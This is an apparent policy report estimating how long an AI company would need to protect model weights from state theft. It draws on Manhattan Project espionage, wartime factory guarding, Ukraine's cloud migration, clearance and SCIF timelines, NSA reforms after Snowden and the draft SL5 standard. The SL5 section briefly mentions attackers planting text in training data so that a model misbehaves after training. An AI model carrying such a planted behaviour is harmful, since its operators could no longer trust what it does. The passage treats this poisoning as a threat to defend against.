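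The most damaging leaks came from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had arrived with the British team, gave the Soviet Union much of what he knew about the bomb. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, helped pass on classified data through his relatives. Theodore Hall, a physicist, began giving secrets to Soviet agents in 1944, when he was still a teenager. Project investigators learned of the Los Alamos espionage only in the late summer of 1945, after the war had ended. The British arrested Fuchs in early 1950, and the public did not learn of Hall's role until the US government released decoded Soviet telegrams in the 1990s.

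The Army had put every measure in the table in place by the time of the worst leaks from Los Alamos, in late 1944 and early 1945. All three spies were authorized to work there. Compartments could limit what each of them saw, but Fuchs needed to understand a good deal about the bomb to do his job. An AI company has the same problem with the researchers who design its best models, and installing its other protections sooner won't solve it.

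The project's security staff thought they had done better. Their official history records more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The National Counterintelligence Center attributes most leaks to carelessness or ignorance and counts only about a hundred cases of espionage. The project's historians wrote that prompt action in each case had stopped the loss of "any substantial amount" of information, in a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Atom bomb espionage*. They could judge only the cases that investigators had detected, which did not include Fuchs and Hall.

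The Manhattan Project is an imperfect guide for a company estimating how long it would take to harden its security. The Army built its main sites on land it had cleared, and the security rules were already in force when most workers arrived. An AI company would have far fewer people than the project, but it would have to change existing buildings, tools and habits. It might also have to move thousands of employees off an old computer network without interrupting their work. The older laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago are a closer comparison, and both had spies before the project's security organization was complete.

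### Inspecting and guarding factories

American factories had to add protection to plants that were already running. The FBI inspected many of them from 1939, opening a file on each plant's defenses and weaknesses, as National Archives' *Classification 99* describes. By February 1941 it had surveyed 1,200 plants with defense orders, the attorney general said in a news report reproduced in Papers Past's *Checking Sabotage in U.S.*

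The FBI expanded quickly to do this. According to an FBI history, each of its 42 field offices had at least one agent trained in plant protection. In October 1940 the press reported that the FBI had cut the training of new agents from 12 weeks to seven, supposedly without making it less thorough (*G-Men Double Their Staff in New York Area* (1940)). The surveys at first described every aspect of a plant, but by 1941 they contained less detail about its operations, according to SNAC's *United States. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, an archival catalogue entry. The Navy took over the surveys of plants that supplied it on 1 June 1941, and the Army did the same on 5 January 1942. Even a perfect survey only identified a plant's weaknesses, and someone still had to correct them by, for example, building fences and hiring guards.

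The Army did not want to supply those guards. According to its official history, the War Department held to a 1919 policy that owners, cities and states should protect property before asking for federal troops. This approach had already failed in the First World War, when states were unwilling to guard federal property for long. The War Department noted this in a February 1940 study, but planners seem to have overlooked it.

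The Army's mobilization plan called for 56 military police battalions to serve inside the country, but only three existed in September 1941. That summer, the head of civilian defense, Fiorello La Guardia, had urged the Army to form the rest soon. Army leaders refused, partly because they feared states would prepare less if they could count on federal soldiers. By the end of October, the states had recruited 108,765 part-time guards, but almost all had full-time jobs and could not stand watch for weeks. The Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, then reluctantly agreed to train eight infantry regiments as military police. The training had barely begun when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

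### After Pearl Harbor

Ten days later, 48,107 soldiers and 13,556 state guardsmen were protecting sites around the country. On 12 December, five days after the attack, *Executive Order 8972* (Roosevelt, 1941) authorized military guards at defense plants and utilities. The country had refused to prepare such a response only a few months earlier.

But the Army got most of these guards by taking soldiers from other work. One regional commander took 416 men from the staff of a training center in Virginia, which nearly stopped the training of about 9,000 others. In southern California, four of seven infantry regiments were on guard duty. General Joseph Stilwell, who commanded there, complained in his journal that everyone wanted soldiers for their own installation and nobody cared whether the Army stopped training. An AI company that moves its best engineers to security after a trigger will have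 similar arguments, and may be able to keep them there for only a few weeks.

The Army started to withdraw its soldiers almost at once. By mid-February 1942 the number on guard had fallen to 31,123, more than three-quarters of them in the far western states. Replacements took longer. The Army had 21 military police battalions for duty at home by May, five months after the attack, and as many as 89 late in the year.

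For most factories, the lasting solution was to use people who already worked there. In the summer of 1942 the Army began to enrol private companies' guards as "auxiliary military police", who remained civilians but had to follow Army rules. The force grew to about 200,000 in 1943. It could expand so fast because the Army was mostly changing the rules for existing guards rather than hiring and training new ones. Even so, the force took between one and two years from Pearl Harbor to reach full size.

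Checking workers was another large job. The Army's Provost Marshal General, whose office dated from July 1941, supervised clearances for employees in war plants, according to National Archives' *Military Agency Records RG 389*. The FBI searched its files for people's names and fingerprints. By 1942 it received 110,000 requests for name checks a month, and by 1944 it held about 10 million fingerprint records, according to Rare Historical Photos' *The fingerprint files of FBI, 1944*. These figures include people who were not factory workers. A name check could reveal only what was already in the files, so it would miss a spy with a clean record.

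### Did the guards stop sabotage?

The Army's historians concluded that the auxiliary police had satisfactorily met the country's needs. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover argued that the absence of enemy sabotage was the only real test of his agency's work. In one wartime year he reported 90 convictions for sabotage, none of them for acts directed from abroad, according to TIME's *Espionage almost none*. Most of the culprits had acted out of malice or spite, or as a prank.

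In a newspaper report preserved by Utah Digital Newspapers, Hoover compared this record with the First World War, when the Black Tom explosion destroyed a munitions depot in New York Harbor. The absence of attacks is weak evidence for any particular defense, because Germany may have sent few saboteurs. Hoover called the capture of eight German agents who landed from submarines in 1942 the FBI's main success against German saboteurs, but the FBI caught them after one turned himself in. No one tested how well a typical factory's guards would have stopped a trained team.

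### How Ukraine moved its data abroad

In early 2022, Russian missiles or troops could destroy the computers that held the Ukrainian government's land registry, tax records and other essential data. Ukrainian law required most government data and some private data to stay on servers inside the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). The government had to change the law and move the data, and it did both very quickly.

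| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 February | Parliament adopts a law on cloud services |
| 24 February | Russia invades; Ukrainian officials and Amazon staff meet in London |
| 26–27 February | Amazon's storage devices reach Ukraine |
| 12 March | Cabinet lets state bodies move their systems to foreign clouds |
| 15 March | Parliament backs a law allowing backup copies of state registers abroad |
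| 16 September | The February law takes effect |

The February law that many accounts credit with allowing the move did not take effect until September, according to *Аналіз регуляторного впливу до проекту постанови Кабінету Міністрів України*, a 2024 analysis of proposed cloud rules by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine’s data to preserve its present and build its future* (2022), for example, describes the law as allowing the move a week before the invasion. The cabinet gave explicit permission in an emergency resolution 16 days after the invasion. Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad* describes both that resolution and the backup law. The Verkhovna Rada's *Ukraine strengthens its cybersecurity under the martial law* (2022), published three days after the vote, reports that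 parliament had adopted the backup law.

The February law still helped Ukraine prepare. Its bill had been before parliament since December 2019, according to the European Business Association, and lawmakers had settled a dispute over a proposed ban on storing data abroad before the cabinet needed an emergency rule. An AI company could also decide in advance who may order a shutdown or move its models, even if it can't yet afford to build every protection.

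Liam Maxwell, who led Amazon's work with governments, had also worked with Ukraine for years before the invasion, and Amazon had been helping Ukrainian organizations with their cyber defenses. On the day Russia invaded, Ukrainian officials and Maxwell's team listed important applications on paper over lunch at the embassy in London, according to The Stack's *AWS saves Ukraine data*. Amazon sent three Snowballs, rugged devices for carrying data, from Dublin through Poland. They were in Ukraine about two days later, roughly two weeks before the cabinet's resolution.

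### Two days for the devices, months for the data

The first devices could carry only a small part of what Ukraine eventually moved. Each Snowball holds up to 80 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon saved over 10PB of vital Ukrainian data using Snowball Edge SSDs*, and by the war's fourth month Amazon had received more than 10 petabytes, or 10,000 terabytes. On one trip, the first three devices could therefore have carried at most

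3 × 80 / 10,000 = 2.4%

of that total. Officials presumably copied the most important registers first, which was the right order if they feared losing Kyiv within days. The Belgian magazine Computable later put the government's total at 15 petabytes, and Amazon's figures from April 2023 include 42 government authorities and 24 universities.

PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, is a better test of a full move because it had to keep serving customers. According to Amazon, it moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of data from 3,500 servers in less than 45 days. That is an average of six applications a day and about a gigabyte of data every second. Amazon Web Services' *Migrating from On Premises to AWS in Less than 43 Days* puts the time at less than 43 days, and its *PrivatBank case study* puts it at two months. The counts may start or end at different points. PrivatBank also needed the central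 bank's permission before it could begin.

Amazon was advertising its service and may have overstated the speed of the move, but even two months would be very fast for a bank with 7,500 cash machines. This is the strongest evidence in this section that an organization under extreme pressure can move large working systems in weeks. The bank moved them to existing data centers run by a specialist company. The case is therefore a reasonable comparison for an AI company moving its models to a secure site it has already built, but it is little help in estimating how long the site would take to build.

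### Protection against the wrong threat

Ukraine mainly wanted its data to survive. Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022) quotes the digital minister as saying that "Russian missiles can’t destroy the cloud". Storing extra copies in several countries protects data from missiles, but each copy is another one that a thief could steal. The backup law addressed some of this risk by banning copies in Russia, in occupied territory and in countries allied with Russia. It allowed them in Ukrainian embassies and foreign clouds. An AI company worried about theft would instead want fewer copies of its model weights, in fewer places.

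Moving data out of a city that may fall helps prevent theft if someone also wipes the servers left behind. Ukraine guarded against theft more directly by restricting access to its company register from the first day of the invasion. CMS Law-Now's *Ukraine further simplifies state registration procedures for legal entities during martial law* (2022) describes this restriction. Businesses soon needed the register again, and by April the government was easing the limits. Containment often has this problem because a company can restrict access to almost anything within a day, but can't maintain the restriction if people need that access to do their jobs.

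Ukraine took much longer to write permanent rules for checking whether cloud providers were secure enough. The law of February 2022 directed the cabinet to set requirements for providers and a way to verify compliance. The ministry was still drafting these in 2024, and the government adopted its rules for state use of cloud services the next year, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services* (2025). The war must have caused some of that delay, but by then state bodies had been keeping essential data with foreign providers for about three years.

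## How long classified buildings, clearances and networks take

Ukraine could move its registers in weeks because the foreign data centers were already running. An American AI company that wanted protection from the most capable states would probably need its government's help, and would then have to follow the government's rules for classified work. Officials would have to approve the people who see the secrets, the rooms they work in and the computers they use. Each approval has its own queue, and the government publishes waiting times for some.

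### Getting a clearance

Even a company with something worth stealing can't get clearances unless a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. The company itself then needs a facility clearance, which includes a check for foreign ownership or influence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does this vetting for most contractors. By late 2027, DCSA aims to finish it within 14 days in 90% of cases and within 30 days in the rest, but these targets don't show how long companies wait now.

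Each employee then goes through three stages, which GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) lists as initiation, investigation and adjudication:

1. The employee fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, debts and foreign contacts, and gives fingerprints.
2. Investigators check records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview people who know the applicant.
3. A different official weighs the findings and decides.

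After that, automated checks of police, financial and other records continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

DCSA gave its newest averages for contractors at a public meeting in September 2026, as ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
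| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The decision now takes longer than the investigation. At the March meeting of the same committee, a forum for government and contractors known as NISPPAC, DCSA said it had worked through its pending investigations so fast that 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases were backed up awaiting a decision, according to the minutes (NISPPAC, 2026). Those applicants had already been investigated, so hiring more investigators would not have helped them.

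The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, reports much shorter times in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The government-wide averages for early 2026 were 148 days at the Top Secret level and 85 at the Secret level. Those averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases and, as ClearanceJobs points out in *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026), include a very large number of military recruits, so an AI company should plan with the contractor figures.

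Clearances for the most sensitive work may take even longer. Intelligence agencies often add a polygraph test and a psychological or medical exam, and the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* puts the average at 9 to 12 months. AI companies have a further problem, because normally only US citizens can get a clearance and many leading AI researchers are not citizens.

### The slowest tenth

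A company that needs 200 cleared people has to wait for the last of them, so the average is less useful than it looks. For decades the government reported only the fastest 90% of cases. In mid-2026 it began to report all of them, and the Performance Accountability Council published both figures for two quarters. In the more recent one, Top Secret-level investigations took 67 days on average for the fastest 90% and 82 days for everyone. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged

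(82 − 0.9 × 67) / 0.1 = 217 days,

more than three times as long as the rest. Adding the contractor averages for the other two stages gives 20 + 217 + 126 = 363 days, or about a year. This is probably an underestimate, since a complicated case is likely to take longer to decide as well as to investigate.

Older figures need even more caution. When GAO checked data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024, it found that 86% of the timeliness figures were wrong, a third of them by 20% or more. Most of the errors came from a calculation that understated the wait, and the same flaw affected much of the data given to Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024. Agencies say they have since corrected the method, but numbers still change without explanation. Jones noticed in *DCSA Processing Times* that the official average for Secret clearances in one quarter fell from 104 days to 92 between two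 reports.

### The backlog

An emergency that affects many companies would add to the queue of pending investigations, which has been far longer than it is today. The queue grew from 190,000 investigations in August 2014 to more than 709,000 in September 2017, according to GAO, and peaked at 725,000 in April 2018, according to DCSA's *FY20 NDAA HR2500 House Report Response*. Some contractors reported that their employees waited 534 days.

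The government then hired more staff and automated some of the work. By October 2019 the backlog was down to just over 300,000, less than half what it had been about 18 months earlier (Defense One, 2020). Top Secret investigations, which had once averaged 411 days, were down to 79, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA Reports Improvements in Security Clearance Processing*. A determined government can speed up vetting, but hiring and training vetting staff takes longer than processing a single clearance.

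The queue fell to a low of 98,000 in January 2026 and had climbed above 152,000 by the summer, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The main report shows 121,000 for the same quarter, apparently because it counts different cases. Part of the rise came from automated checks on people who already had clearances, which produced thousands of alerts that someone had to investigate.

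AI may shorten the wait for a clearance. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quoted a DCSA official who described using AI for many small decisions and then passing the results to a human. The average times DCSA presented three months later were still months long. Faster background checks would leave most of the wait unless adjudication sped up too.

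### Starting before the investigation ends

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people being vetted can start work before the final decision, although only about half of agencies had supplied data. Officials review the questionnaire, the fingerprints and a few record checks that tend to reveal problems, and give preliminary approval if they find none. In mid-2026, preliminary approval took an average of 24 days at the Top Secret level and 11 days at the Secret level.

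A contractor's employee who has permission to start work may still need an interim clearance to read classified information. This clearance rests on similarly limited checks and doesn't normally give access to the most restricted intelligence. The employee then has access for months while the investigation continues.

The risk of granting interim clearances is hard to quantify. About 98% of clearance cases end favorably, according to the official who runs the Defense Department's hearings office, so perhaps four of 200 new applicants would eventually fail. The early checks should catch some of them. But applicants usually fail because of debts, drug use or a false answer rather than espionage, and a careful spy could pass the full investigation too. Relying on an interim clearance mostly means going without the interviews and the slower record checks, which are the best chance of finding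 something the applicant has left out.

Hiring people who already hold clearances is faster and requires fewer compromises. In mid-2026, DCSA took about two days to approve clearance transfers within the Defense Department, but intelligence agencies warn that an existing clearance may not speed up their process at all. An AI company can hire guards, network administrators and security engineers this way, but it can't easily replace its researchers.

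### What a secure room requires

The most sensitive intelligence must be kept and discussed in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which can be a room, a floor or a whole building. The draft SL5 standard for AI companies borrows from the rules for SCIFs.

Builders must make the walls, floor and ceiling one continuous shell, strong enough to show signs of a break-in and dense enough that people outside can't understand a conversation. They bar or baffle large air ducts and install few doors. Staff leave their phones outside. Motion sensors and door alarms report to a monitoring station, and guards must be able to arrive within minutes.

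Computers, screens and cables also give off faint radio signals that a nearby eavesdropper may be able to turn back into text. Protection against this is called TEMPEST. A government specialist looks at the equipment, the building and the neighbors, and may ask for metal shielding in the walls, filters on the power lines or more distance between the computers and the street.

The work has a fixed order:

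1. A government agency agrees that the company needs the room and names an accrediting official.
2. The company submits its design, along with a plan for keeping spies and hidden devices off the construction site.
3. After approval, builders do the work under supervision and document what they put inside the walls.
4. Inspectors check the finished room and its alarms, and the company corrects any faults.
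5. The official accredits the room, and only then may secrets enter it.

Converting an office follows the same five steps. The company saves the time of building foundations and a new structure, but it may have to open finished walls to add soundproofing or shielding. Starting construction before approval is risky because an inspector who objects to something inside a wall can have it torn out.

### Waiting for accreditation

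The government publishes averages for clearances but not for building a SCIF. The best recent figure is for accreditation. Christopher Stolkey, who represents industry on physical security, told NISPPAC in March 2026 that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. In his slides, he attributed the delay to a large backlog at one accrediting organization, so other companies may wait much less. He was also speaking for companies that want faster service, and there is no official figure in the minutes to check his against.

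Disagreement about TEMPEST is part of the trouble. Industry complained that without a central policy, agencies interpret the risk differently and don't reliably accept each other's accreditations. The government was developing a new tool to assess the risk, but Stolkey warned that it tended to rate every case as high, which would force companies to alter rooms they had already built. A company that starts building a SCIF while the rules are changing may have to redo some of the work.

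Contractors can avoid some of these waits. Since January 2026, they have been able to approve their own "open storage" areas, where classified material can stay out overnight, if they follow DCSA's procedures. The most restricted intelligence still requires a SCIF. A pilot program also lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on another company's approved systems instead of building their own. An AI company could use such a service for documents and planning long before it had access to an approved system large enough to train a model.

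### Authorizing networks and clouds

A classified computer system needs its own authorization. The company describes the system and its protections, assessors examine them, and an official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. DCSA told NISPPAC that this took 64 days on average, against a limit of 90, and that it had authorized 548 contractor systems since October. DCSA's averages are among the firmer figures here because they come from an experienced office and many cases.

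However, the 64-day count starts late in the process and leaves out the time to design, buy and install the system. For some kinds of connection, several other defense offices have to approve their own parts before DCSA will begin. Most of the roughly 4,550 systems in use are presumably also much smaller than an AI data center.

Commercial clouds are closer in scale. The CIA chose Amazon in early 2013 to build a Top Secret cloud for the intelligence agencies. IBM protested, but a court let the work go ahead that October. Agencies started using the cloud in the summer of 2014, roughly a year and a half after the award and about ten months after the court's decision. Amazon opened a separate region for Secret work in November 2017.

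Microsoft announced in December 2020 that it had finished building a Top Secret cloud and was working with the government on accreditation. Customers could not use the cloud until August 2021, eight months later, even though Microsoft was an expert supplier and the government wanted the product.

The closest precedent for an AI company is Microsoft's deployment of OpenAI's GPT-4 for the intelligence agencies. In May 2024, Microsoft said it had put the model on a network cut off from the internet. The project had taken 18 months, and the agencies still had to test and accredit the system. The system only had to run a finished model. Training a new one on a similarly isolated network would require far more computers and far more people with access to them.

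### What the NSA ordered after Snowden

The NSA had cleared staff, guarded buildings and classified networks for decades before 2013. Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, still copied about 1.5 million of its classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The agency's response is a good test of how fast an organization can tighten security when it already has the expensive parts.

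In June 2013, the month Edward Snowden's disclosures appeared, the NSA started a list of security measures called "Secure the Net", which grew to 40. Two people would have to be present in data centers and machine rooms. System administrators, who have special powers to maintain systems, would log in with a second proof of identity. The NSA would also have fewer administrators and let fewer people carry data between systems on removable media. In August 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, said the agency was cutting its system administrators by about 90%.

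The director wanted all 40 measures done by June 2015. That month the NSA told Congress it had completed 34. Congress asked for an audit, and auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General spent the first half of 2016 examining seven measures they considered especially important. Their report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), stayed secret until the government released a redacted version in 2017.

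| Measure | NSA's completion date | Auditors' finding, three years after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Count administrators and remove powers they don't need | August 2013 | Effective |
| Sort administrators into tiers with limited powers | December 2014 | Effective |
| Require two people in data centers and machine rooms | None released | Partial; unlocked server racks at three of four sites |
| Add a second login step for administrators | None released | Partial; some high-risk users not covered |
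| Monitor privileged users with software | None released | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | July 2013 | Not effective; number kept rising |
| Reduce the number of people who may transfer data | March 2014 | Not effective; number kept rising |

The last two rows show how an urgent program can go wrong. The NSA didn't know how many privileged users it had in June 2013. The number it had reported came from a manually kept spreadsheet, and it could no longer find that spreadsheet when the auditors asked. Its list of people allowed to transfer data had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's leak. Motherboard noted that the agency therefore had no reliable record of who held the kind of access he had used.

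To count the people with privileged access, the NSA made many of them give it up and apply again. This was a sensible start and took only a few months. But the agency then compared the number of applications with its old, unsupported estimate of how many people had access, called the difference a reduction and marked the job complete. The number of people with access later rose. In some cases, staff declared a security measure finished before writing the internal report on it.

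The NSA objected to parts of the criticism. It called its progress "a good news story", said it had acted quickly because the threat was urgent, and argued that nobody could eliminate the risk from insiders. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted the last point but thought the agency should still have had a strategy and a way to measure results. Both positions are reasonable. Waiting for a full plan in June 2013 would have left obvious weaknesses unfixed, but the NSA didn't assess the overall risks until April 2016, long after the emergency had passed.

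The auditors chose the seven measures because of their risk, so the results don't show how well the other 33 went. Still, an agency with a large budget, a cleared workforce and a very strong motive had fully completed only two of the seven after three years.

### Later leaks from the NSA

Several people took secrets out of the NSA after the reforms began. Nghia Hoang Pho, who developed hacking tools there, carried classified material home from 2010 until March 2015, 21 months after the reforms began. Harold Martin, a contractor, had been hoarding documents at his house for about 20 years when the FBI arrested him in August 2016. The same month, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. The public still doesn't know how the group got the tools, or whether the tools left the NSA before or after 2013.

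The two clearest tests came later. In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor in Georgia, printed a single report on Russian election hacking and mailed it to a news site. In the summer of 2022 Jareh Dalke, who worked at the NSA for less than a month, took several classified documents and later offered them to an FBI employee he believed was a Russian agent.

Investigators identified Winner within days, partly because records showed that only six people had printed the report. Neither she nor Dalke is known to have taken anywhere near the 1.5 million documents that Snowden took. The reforms may have made large thefts harder and small ones easier to trace, though the known cases are too few to show that. Tracing a thief afterwards helps an AI company less than it helped the NSA, because a single file of model weights could be everything the thief wanted.

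### A schedule for 200 people, one building and one network

The NSA started with classified buildings, clearances and networks, whereas an AI company would first have to acquire them. Suppose a company with 1,000 staff decides that 200 of them need Top Secret clearances and will work in one SCIF on one classified network. Also suppose that it has a government sponsor from the first day and converts part of an existing building.

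| Track | Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Facility clearance for the company | 1 month | DCSA's target |
| People | Clearances for all 200 | 12 months | Estimate for the slowest tenth |
| Building | Design and approval of plans | 3 months | Assumption |
| Building | Conversion | 6 months | Assumption |
| Building | Accreditation | 12–18 months | Industry's figure for a backlogged accreditor |
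| Network | Assessment and authorization | 2 months | DCSA's average |

The people can go through vetting while the builders work. Engineers can also design the network, order the equipment and test it elsewhere during that time. But the network's final approval depends partly on the room around it, so the schedule places those two months after accreditation. With the shorter accreditation time, the company finishes after

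max(1 + 12, 3 + 6 + 12 + 2) = max(13, 23) = 23 months.

With the longer one, it takes 29 months. The building determines the completion date in both cases. That would be true even if the industry's figure of 12 to 18 months already included design and construction, because the total would then be 14 to 20 months.

Interim clearances would therefore not bring the finish date forward at all. The staff would have their full clearances months before they had anywhere to use them, and the company would have accepted the extra risk for nothing. Changing the building plan has a much larger effect:

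| Plan | People ready | Room and network ready | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own SCIF, backlogged accreditor | 13 months | 23–29 months | 23–29 months |
| Own SCIF, accreditation in 3 months (assumed) | 13 months | 14 months | 14 months |
| Rented SCIF that is already accredited | 13 months | 3 months | 13 months |
| Rented SCIF, first team already cleared | 1–2 months | 3 months | 3 months, for that team only |

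If the company rents a room, clearances take longer than any other step, so interim approval would shorten the total wait. A government could also move 200 applicants to the front of a queue of 152,000 with little effect on the others, much as Groves sped up Oppenheimer's clearance. It would be harder to shorten construction, or to supply a rented site with enough power and computers to train a leading model.

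The other 800 employees stay outside the SCIF in every version. Before classified work begins, the company would have to decide which research they may continue, which files they can no longer access, and what to do about what they already know.

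## Engineers' estimates for protecting AI models from states

Officials wrote the SCIF rules to protect documents and conversations, not buildings full of AI chips. Since March 2025, a nonprofit project called the SL5 Task Force has been working out what an AI company would need to protect its models from the most capable states. About 100 specialists from AI companies, government security work and data center operators have contributed to the technical work. The group's first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026.

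The draft concentrates on measures that a company has to start years in advance and leaves most ordinary security controls for later versions. It is therefore a good guide to which parts of an upgrade are slow, but it is still an estimate because nobody has built the whole system.

### What the design looks like

The most sensitive models sit in "weight enclaves", sealed networks that also hold every machine needing direct access to the weights. Each enclave must fit in a single building and run only software that the company has tested and signed. Hardware at the boundary limits how much data can leave per second. A larger network surrounds the enclaves, and staff use it to write code and run experiments. It can join several sites over encrypted links but has no internet connection. Staff can use it only from guarded, shielded areas that follow SCIF-like rules.

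Thiergart and colleagues say these measures need years of planning, but they don't give a separate time for most of them. Comparable projects give a rough idea:

| Part | Slow step | Closest evidence on time |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Giving staff what they need without the internet | 18 months for Microsoft to put GPT-4 on an isolated government network |
| Weight enclaves | Rewriting the tools that touch the weights | 1 to 2.5 years for rebuilds at SolarWinds and Microsoft |
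| Vetted staff | Investigating people and setting up monitoring | About a year for the slowest tenth of government clearances |
| Suppliers | Checking manufacturers and their subcontractors | No good comparison |
| Buildings | Designing, building and inspecting shielded rooms | 23 to 29 months in the example of a converted office |
| AI chips | Getting new security features into the design | "Years", according to Thiergart and colleagues |

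The chips probably take longest. The draft calls for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, to block the rest of the computer from reading their memory, encrypt everything they send to each other, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. Chip makers have to include these features before they send a design to the factory, so an AI company that asks too late has to wait for the next generation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already do some of this, but they rely on a protected part of the computer's main processor to isolate their memory. Vendors of commercial products also generally don't promise protection against physical attack.

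An attacker who can run only approved operations might still combine them in a way that leaks data. A company may be able to close this gap without waiting for a chip maker to supply new chips. Its engineers could restrict the chips it has to larger bundles of operations that they have checked as a whole, though this would probably make the company's own software more complicated.

For buildings, the draft follows the SCIF rules and adds shielded racks for machines that process the most sensitive models. The specification requires 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping radio signal by a factor of ten billion. But it lets the company's own security chief accredit the building. In the earlier example of a converted office, dropping the government's 12-month accreditation would cut the building and network work from 23 months to 11, plus the time for the company's own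 inspection. A data center would take longer to build than an office, but the change could save a similar amount of time. No outsider would check the work, however, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question.

The company would also vet its staff. Everyone would fill in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, and for the two most sensitive of five vetting levels, the company would interview applicants and their references. Only people at the top level could enter the guarded areas unescorted or escort others, and two authorized people would always have to be present. Because the network would be available only in those areas, most researchers would need top-level vetting or an escort all day.

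Private vetting avoids the wait for government vetting, and perhaps the government's usual restriction to US citizens. But employers can use only the records the law lets them see, and California and Illinois may restrict how closely they monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and don't know whether it can be good enough without government help.

### A part that nobody can schedule

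The draft treats training data as another supply that an enemy could tamper with. Someone might plant text or code on the internet that makes a model misbehave after training. New data would therefore wait in a separate area for automated screening, and people would review whatever was flagged. No existing screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, and Thiergart and colleagues think a full solution needs a research breakthrough. Money and urgency can't guarantee that breakthrough, even though they can speed up construction.

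Two years earlier, RAND (2024) had also found that some necessary components did not exist yet. It recommended developing something like a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret without releasing it, but adapted to AI models. RAND deliberately left out measures that needed new research or might prove impossible, which it could do because it considered only the theft of weights. The Task Force also wants to prevent sabotage, which raises the problem that has no known solution.

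### What "cannot be retrofitted" means

Thiergart and colleagues warn that these capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent". This is most clearly true of the chips, because a company cannot add a circuit to an installed chip at any price. A company can convert an existing data center, but may have to shut down part of the building to shield the walls and replace the racks. Vetting can start on the day of the trigger if the company can wait for the results.

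IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that drew on 21 experts, concludes that adding security at the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only way. AI companies are building data centers at a record rate, and each one they finish without this security makes a later upgrade harder. Retrofitting may still be possible in some cases, and *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the US government study which existing facilities it could convert. The argument for building security in from the start is therefore best read as a claim about how quickly data centers can be secured.

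### Years of preparation, then a switch

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, rather than run at SL5 from now on. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page about the project, gives the switching time as three to six months. This "harden on trigger" plan requires years of work before the trigger.

The three to six months are easy to misquote as the total hardening time. If a company still has *r* months of preparation left when the trigger arrives, and activation takes *a* months, then

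hardening time = r + a.

Suppose a company is on schedule in December 2026. It would be ready between the start of 2028 and the end of 2029, so *r* is between 13 and 36 months. A trigger now would lead to working SL5 protection after

13 + 3 = 16 months at best, and 36 + 6 = 42 months at worst,

unless the emergency sped up the preparation. A company that hadn't started would need longer.

Six months seems possible for the second stage if the preparation is complete and the staff have practiced. The company would have to move its weights into the enclaves and its researchers into the guarded areas, then test everything. Ukraine's PrivatBank took at most about two months to move 270 applications to data centers that were already running. Government customers waited eight months to use Microsoft's Top Secret cloud after Microsoft had finished building it, but a company that approved its own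 facility could avoid much of that wait.

The preparation is the weaker assumption, because companies would have to pay for buildings and chip features they may never need. The SL5 Task Force itself thinks that, without a special effort, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research. There has been some progress since the draft. *Guy*, a profile of one of the engineers by the research program MATS, describes the team as building mock SL5 data centers with leading AI companies and aiming for 2028. Timing a rehearsed switch in one of these data centers would give the first real measurement of *a*.

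### A national sprint

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, made a similar proposal in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* in 2025, but with the US government in charge. He estimated that the country was still years away from being able to protect its AI systems against hostile states. He called for a coordinated effort over the next two to three years, a period that is a policy target rather than a construction schedule.

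Under Nevo's plan for buildings, the government would first study the options, then build small pilot facilities, and finally build full-scale secure data centers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It would own the large sites and run them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories. Nevo doubts that companies would pay for all this themselves, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind any rival that spent less on security.

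The pilot facilities matter most for a company with little warning. They could run a finished model but not train a large new one from scratch. Nevo suggests using them as "emergency" shelters for models that turn out, after training, to need the strongest protection. A company could move its weights there while the larger site was under construction, though it would still have to delete every other copy. A small shelter is much cheaper than a full data center, and it would let the company protect its most valuable weights without waiting for the larger site, which is the longest delay.

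Nevo also suggests stockpiling critical components, as the government does with oil. This would help with a sudden upgrade, although AI chips go out of date much faster than oil.

### Slowing a thief with a narrow connection

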